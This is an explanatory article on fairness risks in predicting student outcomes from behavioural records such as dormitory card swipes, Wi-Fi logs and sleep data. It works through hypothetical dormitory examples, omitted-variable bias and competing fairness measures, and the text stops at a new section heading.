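# Fairness risks of predicting student outcomes from behaviour: sleep, dormitory access and other stand-ins for disadvantage

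## What is predicted about students, from which records, and who bears the errors

Student outcome prediction uses data that a university already holds or can collect to estimate how a student will do. Many universities buy or build early warning systems, which score students by their risk of failing or leaving and pass the list to staff. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a study based on records from a public college in Ontario, describes the hope that staff who know early which students are at risk can step in and keep more of them enrolled.

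Systems that predict student outcomes can run on school grades and application details alone. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also tried records of daily behaviour, such as when students sleep, when they return to the dormitory, whether they eat breakfast and how often they open the course website. These habits vary with income, paid work, illness, disability and housing. A model without data on these factors can therefore still treat poorer or sicker students differently, and its errors can affect them more than other students.

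### The outcomes and the records

Most models predict a student's grade average for the term, failure in a particular course, or dropout from the degree. Researchers first have to turn each of these into a yes or a no. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Centered Early Prediction Models for Academic Performance in Real-World Contexts*, used phone and sleep-tracker data from an American university and counted every student with a grade average of 3.2 or lower, on a four-point scale, as a low performer. That threshold matched the university's own average, so the low performers include students whom most people would call competent. *Early Prediction of Student Performance Using Bayesian Updating with Informative Priors* (2026) set its threshold at 3.3 on the German scale, roughly a C-minus. This is deliberately above the pass mark, so as to include students who would only just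 pass but could use help, and it classed about half of each year group as at risk. For dropout, McConvey and colleagues adopted their college's definition of failure, which covers anyone who did not complete the programme within its allowed period, so students who ran out of money, transferred elsewhere or failed the exams all get the same label.

The behavioural records come from about half a dozen sources. A wrist-worn sleep tracker logs, minute by minute, whether the wearer is asleep, restless or awake. Phone sensors add location, movement, calls and when the screen goes on and off. At some universities, students use a single campus card to enter the dormitory and library and to pay for meals, showers and hot water, so the card's records cover much of their day. *Predicting Academic Performance for College Students* (Yao, Lian and colleagues, 2019) used nearly three years of such records,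 including dormitory entries and exits, for 6,597 students in China. *Orderness Predicts Academic Performance* (2017) used the card records of 18,960 undergraduates.

Campus Wi-Fi requires even less of students, who only have to carry a phone. Das Swain, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging WiFi Network Logs to Infer Social Interactions*, print a sample log entry that gives the time, an anonymous user number, the device's address, and the building and room of the access point it connected to. *WiSleep* (2021) uses such data to estimate how long students sleep without putting a tracker on them. Course websites record logins and clicks. *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026) combined these with early marks and survey answers to predict failure in a first-year computing course.

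### From a door log to a flag

A hypothetical second-year student lives in a dormitory and works five nights a week in a bar that closes at one in the morning. At half past one, the dormitory door reader stores her card number, the door and the time.

Raw card swipes are of little use to a model, so analysts turn them into behavioural features, which are numbers computed from records of what a student does. Yao and colleagues had no measurement of sleep, so they used the first card record of the day as the waking time and the last as the bedtime, and kept each student's most frequent hour. This method puts the bar worker's bedtime between one and two. If she worked only two nights a week, her other five nights would determine the value, and this feature would not reflect her job at all.

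Other features measure how regular a student's life is. For showers, Yao and colleagues computed the entropy

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i),

where p(i) is the probability that the student showers in hour i of the day. Someone who always showers in the same hour gets H = 0. Someone who splits showers evenly between two hours gets log 2, and the value grows as the times spread out. They treated a high value as a lack of "orderliness", a part of the personality trait psychologists call conscientiousness. Changing work shifts will spread out a student's showers just as well as a disorderly character will.

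The analyst then fits a model that links the features of past students to their known results. In logistic regression, one of three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried, the model gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. If past students with late last swipes tended to get poor grades, lateness will usually get a weight that raises the risk score. Yao and colleagues fitted their model, which ranks students against each other, on one year group of 3,352 and tested it on the following year group of 3,245. A university would have to do much the same, judging each new cohort by what happened to an earlier one.

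Suppose the bar worker's score is 0.46. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, Kizilcec and Lee (2020) write the decision as a rule: flag the student as at risk if the score is above a threshold t. If t is 0.5, the default cut-off in *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?*, she is not flagged. In *Aequitas*, a toolkit for checking models for bias, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) describe another method, common in public services, in which staff rank everyone by score and act on the top k, where k is the number of people they have the resources to help. If an advisor can see forty students and the bar worker ranks thirty-eighth, she is flagged. If shorter hours left the advisor time for only thirty, she would not be flagged, even though her score was the same.

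In the last step, an advisor acts on the list. McConvey and colleagues describe a hypothetical advisor who spends a month working through forty names, arranging meetings, drafting support plans and putting students in touch with tutors and financial aid counsellors. In their example, the college bought the system from an outside company and cannot find out why a student received a given score. The bar worker's advisor would likewise see a name and a flag, but not the door log or any mention of a bar.

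### Proxies, protected characteristics and base rates

The student's job raised her score even though nobody in this chain recorded that she had one. Her late return to the dormitory served as a proxy, a variable that carries information about another variable the model was not given. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes a proxy's capacity, or how accurately it can recreate the hidden trait, from its use, or whether it helps determine the prediction.

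Records differ in how much they reveal about a hidden trait. Suppose 100 of 1,000 dormitory residents work nights, and 120 residents usually come back after 1 a.m., including 80 of the night workers. A resident picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of working nights, but one who usually comes back after 1 a.m. has a 67 per cent chance. A combination of features that are harmless on their own can also reveal a hidden trait. An analyst may even infer the trait deliberately. *Surf or sleep?* (2022), a study of bedtimes based on internet-access records, computed a measure of each student's financial status from campus-card payments.

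Legal writers tend to use "proxy" more narrowly. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) reserves the term for a neutral-looking feature that stands in for a protected characteristic, a trait on which discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Disability means a physical or mental impairment with a substantial and long-term adverse effect on a person's ability to carry out normal daily activities, which can include lasting depression. So if a model flags a student with depression because of long hours in bed, that feature may well be standing in for a protected characteristic. The bar worker is in a weaker legal position, because neither low income nor paid work is on the list. Researchers can also examine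 differences between groups the law does not protect, and Kizilcec and Lee cite studies that compared rural with urban students and slow with fast learners.

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. If 30 per cent of night workers and 12 per cent of other students fail a course, those are the two groups' base rates. A model that picks up this difference will flag night workers more often even if it is no less accurate about them, and competing measures of fairness differ largely in whether they allow this. Base rates also depend on where the line between success and failure is drawn and on how fair the grades are. Kizilcec and Lee point out that gaps in college grades can reflect unequal access to learning resources or prejudice among graders, and a model fitted to those grades will reproduce the gap.

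### How disadvantage gets into a behavioural record

Sometimes disadvantage causes the behaviour. A student who works until 1 a.m. sleeps less, or later, because of her job. The survey *Sleep disparities in the first month of college* links both financial burden and employment to how long students sleep. Her poor sleep may be part of what lowers her grades, but advice about bedtime habits will not help her much, because she stays up to earn money she needs.

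In other cases the behaviour is a symptom of illness. Depression can keep a student in bed for ten hours and in her room for most of the rest of the day, and it can also lower her marks. The long sleep then predicts the low marks without causing them. Kizilcec and Lee warn more generally that a model learns which things occur together, and that people who use it easily mistake this for cause and effect. Staff would be making this mistake if they responded to a flag by telling an ill student to get up earlier. The data are rarely enough to establish the reason for the behaviour. Yao and colleagues had card records and grades but nothing on health or employment, and they suggested addiction to online games as the explanation for very late bedtimes. A gamer, a bar worker and a student with insomnia can all have the same value for bedtime.

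The third possibility is that the student's behaviour is unremarkable and the record is missing or wrong. Commuters have no dormitory door log, and a resident who walks in behind a friend doesn't swipe a card. Yao and colleagues note that some students mostly order takeaway food or study in their rooms, which the campus card cannot record. Wi-Fi logs also have gaps, because a phone may disconnect when its screen locks. Students who don't own a sleep tracker will be missing from any system that relies on students' own devices.

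Analysts have to compensate for missing data, and how they do so can matter as much as the real data. For their logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues filled missing values with the average of the students on whom they fitted the model, so a student who didn't wear her tracker for a week is assigned the average student's sleep. Yao and colleagues instead pulled each student's prediction towards those of people who often swiped their cards at the same place within the same minute. The prediction for a student with few records of her own therefore depends partly on who swipes near her, for example in the canteen queue.

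Missing data can also be a proxy for disadvantage. iPhones did not release data on app use, and their owners made up 80 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' participants in one year and 70 per cent in the next. The researchers dropped the feature. Had they kept it, the presence of a value would have identified Android users, who are generally less well off according to research the paper cites.

Rules that work for most people can fail for those with unusual hours. Zhang and colleagues identified a student's home as a place where the phone stayed for more than three days in a row and for at least 80 per cent of each night, from midnight to six. A student who works in a bar and gets home at half past one is there for only four and a half of those six hours, or 75 per cent, and she has only two nights off a week. Taken literally, the rule finds no home for her, which makes every feature that measures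 time at home wrong too.

### Missed students and needless flags

A model can miss a student who goes on to struggle, or needlessly flag one who goes on to do well. McConvey and colleagues give an invented example of each. A nineteen-year-old, the first in her family to attend college, is managing well but is on her advisor's list because of her postal code, funding source and family background. An international student who is struggling with coursework in his third language is not flagged, because international students in the past mostly completed their programmes. The advisor learns that he exists when he fails to register for the next term. Their data included enrolment records but no sleep or dormitory records, though a model that used door swipes could flag a student for a late swipe as easily as for a postal code.

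The research literature calls these errors false positives and false negatives, but which is which depends on the outcome a study treats as positive. For Kizilcec and Lee the positive is a predicted dropout, so a false positive is a student flagged needlessly. For McConvey and colleagues it is predicted success, so a false positive is a student who should have been flagged but wasn't.

Lowering a model's cut-off generally means fewer missed students and more needless flags, and raising it does the reverse. Which error is more worrying depends on what happens to students who are flagged. Saleiro and colleagues suggest concentrating on missed people when the intervention is mainly assistance, and on needless flags when it is expensive or could hurt the person.

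If a flag brings an offer of tutoring, a student who is missed loses more than one who is flagged needlessly. But a needless flag also does harm. It uses up a place, and the student may take it as a sign that she does not belong. Kizilcec and Lee add that instructors may lower their expectations of flagged students and treat them in ways that depress their work. If a flag brings only a warning letter, those harms remain and there is little help to offset them. If a flagged student loses her funding, the needless flag does more harm than the missed one. A missed student keeps the money and has no reason to complain, while a needless flag takes support away from someone who was going to pass and who may now fail without it. The university would then fit its next model to records in which her failure appears to confirm the flag. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) similarly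 distinguishes between detaining somebody needlessly and offering a supportive programme to somebody who would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

The same reversal applies to groups. Suppose a model flags night workers too readily. If flagged students get tutoring, night workers receive more than their share of it and others go without, but if flagged students lose funding, night workers lose money that equally capable classmates keep. The model, scores and error counts are identical in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell which group the errors harm without knowing what the university does with a flag.

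Support also makes the errors harder to count. A student who is flagged, gets a tutor and then passes looks the same in the records as a student who was flagged needlessly. McConvey and colleagues met a version of this problem because their college had run support programmes for years but could not supply a list of who had received help.

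## How behaviour can stand in for disadvantage, and how unequal impact is measured

The bar worker's late card swipe raised her risk score although no record mentioned her job. A hypothetical dormitory of 1,000 students shows how this can happen. Three hundred of them come from low-income families, and half of those 300 usually return late because they have night jobs. A fifth of the other 700 also return late, for various reasons. Over the year, 30 per cent of the low-income students fail, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Within each group, students who return late are as likely to fail as those who don't.

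Late returners still fail more often overall. Of the 290 late returners, 59 fail (20 per cent), including 45 of the 150 low-income students and 14 of the 140 others. Of the 710 students who return earlier, 101 fail (14 per cent), including 45 low-income students and 56 others. A model fitted to the door log and the grades, without income data, will therefore give late returners a higher risk score. If the university flags everyone whose score is above the average failure rate of 16 per cent, it flags all the late returners and nobody else, which means 50 per cent of the low-income students and 20 per cent of the others.

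These flags barely predict failure. Within each income group, late returners are no more likely to fail than other students, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. For the whole dormitory it is 0.55, and the small gain comes entirely from income. If a flag brought tutoring, the university would offer it to 126 better-off students who would pass anyway, but not to 45 low-income students who come home early and fail.

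### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) gives three conditions for it: a factor affects the outcome, the analysis leaves it out, and it is correlated with something the analysis keeps. The variable that stays in then picks up part of the effect of the missing one. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, works out the size of the distortion for linear regression. Suppose that, apart from random noise, the outcome follows

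y = b₀ + b₁x + βs,

where x is a legitimate feature, such as late return, and s is the sensitive trait, here low income. If the analyst leaves out s, the weight on x comes out as

b₁ + β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x).

In the dormitory, b₁ is zero because late return has no effect of its own, and β is 0.20, the gap between failure rates of 30 per cent for low-income students and 10 per cent for the others. For a yes-or-no feature, the fraction is a difference in shares. Low-income students make up 52 per cent of late returners and 21 per cent of the rest, which gives 0.31. Multiplying 0.20 by 0.31 gives about 0.06, the six-point difference in failure rates between late returners and the rest that the model picked up. More data does not shrink this difference, which disappears only if income has no effect on failure or no connection with return time.

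The distortion can also make an existing gap worse. In Žliobaitė's invented data on ten salaries, each year of education adds 100 to a person's pay, and immigrants get 500 less than natives with the same education. A regression that leaves out ethnicity estimates that each year of education adds 128, and that the base salary is 602 instead of the true 1,000. The immigrants have less schooling, so overestimating the reward for education puts them at a disadvantage.

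An auditor who holds the sensitive data can fit the model with and without the sensitive trait and compare the weights. In the dormitory, the weight on late return falls from 0.06 to zero once the model includes income. Colorado's insurance regulator proposed a test of this kind in a 2023 draft rule. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the draft treats any variable whose weight shifts as a possible source of unfair discrimination. Tschantz points out that a weight may also shift because of the fitting method. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, can split the weight evenly between two features that carry the same information, so one feature's weight may halve when the other is added.

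A simpler check is to see how well the other features predict the trait. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses the AUC of this prediction to measure how strong a dataset's proxies are. In the dormitory, late return alone would give an AUC of 0.65. This shows that a model could partly reconstruct income, but not how far a particular model does so.

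### Other causes behind the same records

The same door log and grades could have different explanations. Late nights might harm students' work, so that students who return late have a 20 per cent risk of failing and others have a 14 per cent risk, whatever their income. Or low-income and better-off students might return late for different reasons. Low-income late returners might have steady jobs that pay the rent, and so fail less often than low-income students without such jobs, while better-off late returners are mostly out drinking and fail more often than other better-off students. The table gives the number of failures under each explanation.

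| Explanation | Low-income, late (150) | Low-income, earlier (150) | Others, late (140) | Others, earlier (560) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late return reflects income | 45 (30%) | 45 (30%) | 14 (10%) | 56 (10%) |
| Late nights lower grades | 30 (20%) | 21 (14%) | 29 (21%) | 80 (14%) |
| Reasons differ by group | 17 (11%) | 31 (21%) | 42 (30%) | 70 (12.5%) |

The failures in each row total 59 among the late returners and 101 among the other students, so a model without income data gives each student the same score and flag in every row.

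An analyst who knew each student's family income could compute the failure rates within each group and see which row they resemble. Comparing the weight on late return with and without income would reveal the dormitory where late return reflects income, but not the one where the reasons for it differ by group. There the weight barely changes, from 0.061 to 0.067, because the two opposite patterns partly cancel, so the analyst has to fit the two groups separately.

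Even if late returners fail more often in both groups, an illness such as depression may cause both the late nights and the low marks. To rule this out, the university would need data on why students return late, including their working hours and health, and ideally records of the same students before and after they took a night job. An experiment would be better still, such as a lottery that moved some students' shifts to the afternoon at the same pay. This would separate the effect of late nights from the effect of being short of money.

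Small groups are a further obstacle. The dormitory has 150 low-income late returners and 150 low-income students who come home earlier. Even if both groups have the same long-run failure rate of 30 per cent, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to ten percentage points in a single year, and the effect in question is only six points. A university could therefore have all the right variables for a thousand residents and still be unable to tell whether late nights matter.

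### Deleting the protected characteristic

The dormitory model never had income data, but behaviour can stand in for it. The same problem arises when an analyst removes sex, race or disability from a model's inputs, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes this approach as generally insufficient because features such as location can encode the missing trait. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) tested it on the Adult data, a standard set of American census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000. Removing gender barely changed the models' accuracy or the disparity between men and women.

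If the model includes income, every low-income student scores 30 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent, so the university flags all 300 low-income students and nobody else. This is more accurate, but the university now treats students with identical records differently because of their parents' earnings. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* describes this as a choice between latent and explicit discrimination.

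Žliobaitė proposes fitting the model with the trait included, then replacing the trait's term with the same constant for everybody. In the dormitory, this correctly gives late return a weight of zero, but every student then scores 16 per cent, so the 300 students whose real risk is 30 per cent no longer stand out. That is good if flagged students lose funding, but bad if they get a tutor.

Studies in education have found different effects from adding demographic data to predictive models. Kizilcec and Lee cite research on college admissions in which adding race made predictions more accurate and raised the share of black applicants whom the model expected to succeed. They also cite a dropout model, built on a registrar's records, whose accuracy and fairness did not change when the researchers added demographic data. We can't infer much from either study about door logs or sleep data, which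 may reveal more about a student's circumstances than a transcript does. A university that never collects a trait such as race cannot check whether its model affects racial groups unequally, because every measure of unequal impact below requires the auditor to know each student's group.

### When the grade itself carries disadvantage

The example so far has assumed that grades reflect what students know. Suppose that a course has compulsory quizzes at eight in the morning, and that 30 of the 90 low-income students who fail know the material but slept through the quizzes after a night shift. A model that predicted the recorded failures perfectly would miss no failing students and flag no passing ones in either group, so an audit based on those grades would find nothing wrong. McConvey and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, where every fairness figure depends on the college's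 definition of success.

How much it matters depends on the decision. The recorded grade is a reasonable target for offering support, since the 30 students will lose the credit and could use some help, but it is a poor target for judging who has the ability to hold a scholarship.

Ceccon and colleagues tested how much damage biased outcomes do, using seven standard datasets covering subjects such as income, credit and medical images, but not students. They changed varying shares of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones in the data used to fit the models, then tested the models on unaltered records. In the census data, the model fitted without these changes correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, a gap of 0.08. Changing a fifth of the women's good outcomes raised the gap to 0.21, and changing all of them raised it to 0.55. By contrast,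 removing 80 per cent of the women from the data raised it only to 0.09.

Biased outcomes did the most harm where the remaining features predicted group membership well. In the census data, those features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93. In a dataset on employment, where they predicted ethnicity with an AUC of only 0.68, changing every good outcome raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.09. When the researchers removed the strongest proxies one by one, biased outcomes did less harm. Late return alone, with an AUC of 0.65, would be a weak proxy, but a model built on years of card swipes can combine it with many others.

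### Measures based on flags and scores

In the formulas below, F = 1 means the model flags a student and Y = 1 means the student goes on to struggle. Group a is the disadvantaged group and group b is everyone else, so P(F = 1 | a) is the share of the disadvantaged group that the model flags.

The disparate impact ratio compares rates of favourable decisions:

P(favourable | a) / P(favourable | b).

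Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, consider a decision-maker fair on this measure when the ratio is close to 1. Under a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a warning sign. If a flag costs money, the favourable decision is no flag. In the dormitory, 50 per cent of low-income students and 80 per cent of the others are not flagged, so the ratio is 0.63. If a flag brings tutoring, the favourable decision is a flag, which 50 per cent of low-income students and 20 per cent of the others receive. The ratio is then 0.4, and the better-off students have the lower rate.

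The four-fifths rule is also easy to pass when flags are rare. If a model flagged 5 per cent of low-income students and 2 per cent of the others, the ratio of the shares not flagged (95 and 98 per cent) would be 0.97, even though low-income students were two and a half times as likely to be flagged.

Demographic parity requires equal flag rates:

P(F = 1 | a) = P(F = 1 | b).

Auditors usually report the difference, which is 30 percentage points in the dormitory. This measure does not take the students' actual outcomes into account. Kizilcec and Lee see this as its main limitation, since a group that drops out more often might reasonably get more flags.

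Equal opportunity compares only students who do well, and requires that equal shares of them escape a flag:

P(F = 0 | Y = 0, a) = P(F = 0 | Y = 0, b).

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for students who struggle, so that the model misses equal shares of them:

P(F = 0 | Y = 1, a) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, b).

In the dormitory example, the model needlessly flags 50 per cent of the low-income students who succeed and 20 per cent of the other students who succeed. It misses 50 per cent of the low-income students who fail and 80 per cent of the others who fail. Both gaps are 0.3, but researchers combine them into a single equalized odds figure in different ways. Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*, add the two gaps, which gives 0.6. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that estimate what students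 have mastered, reports the larger gap, which gives 0.3. Readers who compare equalized odds across papers need to check which version each one used.

Calibration concerns the score S before anyone applies a cut-off:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, b) = s.

Late returners in the dormitory have a score of 20 per cent, but 30 per cent of those with low incomes fail and only 10 per cent of the others do, so the score is not calibrated for either group. A related measure, predictive parity, requires that flags be right equally often in both groups, P(Y = 1 | F = 1, a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, b). A plainly unfair model can meet this requirement. In Kizilcec and Lee's example, 25 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women drop out. A model flags every man and only a few women, chosen so badly that only a quarter of them drop out. Its flags are right 25 per cent of the time for both sexes, but nearly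 all the women who need help go without it.

The next table applies these measures to the three dormitories. Each cell gives the percentage for low-income students and then for the others.

| Measure | Late return reflects income | Late nights lower grades | Reasons differ by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students flagged | 50 / 20 | 50 / 20 | 50 / 20 |
| Flags that are right | 30 / 10 | 20 / 21 | 11 / 30 |
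| Struggling students missed | 50 / 80 | 41 / 73 | 65 / 63 |
| Successful students flagged needlessly | 50 / 20 | 48 / 19 | 53 / 17 |

The three dormitories have identical flag rates and nearly identical rates of needless flags, so an auditor who looked only at those measures would think they had the same problem. The share of flags that are right distinguishes them best. Where late nights actually lower grades, a flag is equally likely to be right for both groups. Successful low-income students still get needless flags two and a half times as often as successful students in the other group, because more of them come home late.

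A useless model can also score perfectly on most of these measures. Le Quy and colleagues tested six methods for predicting who would pass the bar exam, using 1991 admission records from 163 American law schools, and compared the results by race. One method, designed to be fair, had gaps of exactly zero on demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on students who passed and on students who failed, was 0.5, the same as a model that predicts everybody will pass.

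### ABROCA and its critics

Flag rates and error rates depend on the cut-off, so researchers who have not settled on one often use the ROC curve. For every possible cut-off, this curve plots the share of struggling students whom the model flags against the share of successful students whom it flags needlessly. The AUC is the area under it. ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROCₐ(t) − ROC_b(t)| dt,

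where t is the rate of needless flags. It is zero when the curves coincide. A model may be better for one group at strict cut-offs and better for the other at lenient ones, and in a simple comparison of AUCs the two differences would cancel. ABROCA adds them up instead.

ABROCA can be zero for a model that treats groups very differently. In the dormitory where late return reflects income, the model does no better than guessing within each group, so both ROC curves run along the diagonal and ABROCA is zero. Yet the university flags 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. In the law school data, Naive Bayes had the lowest ABROCA of the six methods, at 0.03, but by far the largest equalized odds gap, at 0.81 out of a maximum of 2.

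A more recent criticism is that ABROCA can be above zero by chance alone. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model that was equally accurate for two groups of students, with an AUC of 0.8 for both, so any ABROCA above zero was noise. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test data, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. Because ABROCA measures the absolute difference between the two groups' curves, random variation in the curves can only increase it. The inflation was worse when one group or one outcome was much rarer than the other, as minority students and dropouts often are. It was also worst when the two groups' AUCs were close, which is when ABROCA is supposed to reveal something that the AUCs do not.

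*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) proposes a remedy in which the researcher shuffles the group labels among the students many times, recomputes ABROCA after each shuffle, and counts how often the shuffled value exceeds the real one. This test protects against false alarms but often misses real gaps. With 1,000 test students split evenly, it had the customary 80 per cent chance of finding a gap only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 students were too few. When nine in ten students belonged to one group or had the same outcome, the chance of finding a 0.1 gap remained low even with 2,000 students.

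*Accuracy Is Not Enough* runs the shuffling test on all 44 of its comparisons and corrects for their number. Without the correction, about two would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if no gaps existed.

### Small groups

Chance affects every measure that compares groups, and the size of a group is a poor guide to how much. A missed-student rate depends only on the students who struggled. If a sample has 50 low-income students and 10 per cent of them struggle, the rate is based on five people and can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. With 30 struggling students and a rate of 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, using the usual formula 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the rate and n is the number of struggling students.

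McConvey and colleagues had more than 42,000 students in their test data, but only 42 were in the category that combined non-binary students with those whose gender was unknown. The published rates imply that 24 of the 42 did not complete their programmes and that the model missed three of them, or 12.5 per cent. After the researchers recalibrated the scores, the model missed seven, or 29 per cent, so a difference of four students moved the rate by 17 points. Error rates become even more sensitive to a few students when an auditor combines traits, such as disability and low income, because each combination has fewer students in it.

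### Why the measures conflict

Larger samples would not make the measures agree. Suppose a better model than the door log misses 20 per cent of struggling students and wrongly flags 20 per cent of successful ones in each dormitory group, which satisfies equalized odds exactly. Of the 300 low-income students, 90 fail. The model flags 72 of them and 42 of the 210 who pass, so 63 per cent of its 114 flags are right. Of the other 700 students, 70 fail. The model flags 56 of them and 126 of the 630 who pass, so 31 per cent of its 182 flags are right. The model also breaks demographic parity, since it flags 38 per cent of the low-income students and 26 per cent of the others.

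Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that ties these quantities together. If p is the base rate and v the share of flags that are right, then

needless-flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − missed-student rate).

Two groups with different values of p cannot have the same v and the same two error rates unless the model makes no needless flags. Suppose the university requires 63 per cent of flags to be right in both groups and still misses 20 per cent of struggling students. The needless-flag rate among better-off students must then fall to 5 per cent, but it stays at 20 per cent among low-income students. A low-income student who was going to pass is therefore four times as likely to be flagged as a better-off student who was going to pass.

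Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company that made the program replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had reoffended. With base rates that far apart, under the equation, a score that meets the company's test cannot have equal error rates for both groups.

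Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version that needs no cut-off. They consider calibration together with two balance conditions: students who struggle should have the same average score in both groups, and so should students who do well. All three hold together only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. The reason takes one line of algebra. With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals its base rate p. If x is the average score of those who do well and y the average of those who struggle, then (1 − p)x + py = p, and so

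x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

If struggling students in both dormitory groups have an average score of 60 per cent, successful low-income students must average 17 per cent and successful better-off students 4 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it applies to an advisor's private estimates as much as to a computer's.

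A university can equalise the error rates by setting a different cut-off for each group, but Kizilcec and Lee note that two students with the same score may then be treated differently because of their group. Some unfairness is unrelated to the theorem. In the dormitory where reasons for late return differ by group, 16 per cent of each group fail, so the conditions are compatible. The flags are still right 11 per cent of the time for low-income students and 30 per cent for the others, because the model treats late return as the same signal for everyone, a problem that better data could fix.

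### Matching the measure to the use of a flag

When a flag brings tutoring or an advisor's time, an auditor should compare missed-student rates across groups. Equalized odds requires these rates to be equal, but equal opportunity in its usual form does not. If help is scarce, the share of flags that are correct also matters.

When a flag takes something away from students, equal opportunity is the natural test because it compares how often successful students in each group are flagged needlessly. Chouldechova's analysis of penalties shows how to measure the loss when a system fails this test. If every flagged student loses the same amount, successful students in the group with more needless flags lose more on average, by that amount times the gap in needless-flag rates. In the dormitory where late return reflects income, the gap is 30 percentage points. If a flag cost $2,000 in aid, successful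 low-income students would lose on average $600 more than other successful students.

Some systems give a score to an advisor, who decides what to do with it. These scores must be calibrated, or an advisor who reads "20 per cent" would underestimate the risk for one group and overestimate it for the other. But calibration is not enough. In the dormitory where late nights lower grades, the scores are calibrated almost exactly, and one group is still needlessly flagged more often than the other.

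When the university has reason to distrust the grades, it can use demographic parity or the disparate impact ratio, which compare only how often each group is flagged. Ceccon and colleagues consider demographic parity especially relevant where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain. AUC and ABROCA, with a test of whether differences could be due to chance, can help a university choose between candidate models before it sets a cut-off. The dormitory case, where ABROCA is zero, shows that these measures cannot establish whether the flags themselves are fair.

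A university that used one list both to offer tutoring and to review scholarships would need to audit it separately for each use. Lowering the cut-off to miss fewer low-income students would improve the tutoring result but worsen the scholarship result, because it would flag more students needlessly.

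## Surveys and sleep measurements: which students sleep less and who lives on campus

The example of the 1,000-student dormitory assumes that half of the low-income residents return late, compared with a fifth of the others. Researchers have seldom compared return times by income, but they have often compared how long, how late and how regularly different groups of students sleep. Their results depend on whether they measured sleep or asked students about it, and on whether they adjusted for other differences between the groups. An unadjusted gap is the total difference between two groups, while an adjusted gap is the difference that remains between students who are similar in other respects, such as money worries or stress. Adjusted gaps help explain why groups differ, but the predictions of a model given sleep records and no financial information will reflect the unadjusted gap.

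### One survey question put to 6,002 students

Baylor University in Texas surveys its first-year students a few weeks into the autumn term, partly to find those who may need help or may leave. *Sleep disparities in the first month of college* used the answers of 6,002 students from the 2017 and 2018 surveys, which about 94 per cent of first-years completed. Students reported how many hours they slept on most weekday nights. About 48 per cent reported fewer than seven hours, which the researchers counted as short sleep, and 1.7 per cent reported more than nine, counted as long sleep.

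The researchers compared groups by their odds of short sleep, which are the number of students who sleep short divided by the number who sleep a normal seven to nine hours. The odds for students from racial and ethnic minorities were 1.49 times those for white students. Given how common short sleep was, this means roughly 55 per cent of minority students and 45 per cent of white students slept short. Women's odds were 1.22 times men's. First-generation students, whose parents had no four-year degree, were about as likely as others to sleep short (1.04 times the odds, with a margin of error from 0.91 to 1.19).

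The odds of long sleep were 1.62 times as high for first-generation students and 2.06 times as high for minority students. These estimates are imprecise because they are based on only about 100 long sleepers, and the first-generation figure could be anywhere from 1.04 to 2.53.

The researchers then adjusted for financial burden, employment, stress, sense of belonging, age, subject, living off campus and membership of a sports team. The gaps for women and first-generation students were no longer significant. Minority students still had 1.31 times the odds of short sleep and 1.87 times the odds of long sleep, but the long-sleep gap lost significance when the researchers dropped the 1.2 per cent of students who gave implausible answers, such as two or thirteen hours.

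Financial burden and stress were associated with both short and long sleep. But students reported their finances, stress and sleep in the same survey, so the data cannot establish which came first. Stress may keep students awake, and poor sleep may make them more stressed. Either way, even if a university gave a model only students' hours of sleep, very long sleep would provide some information about whether a student had money trouble or was the first in their family at university.

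### Dormitory residents and the missing gaps

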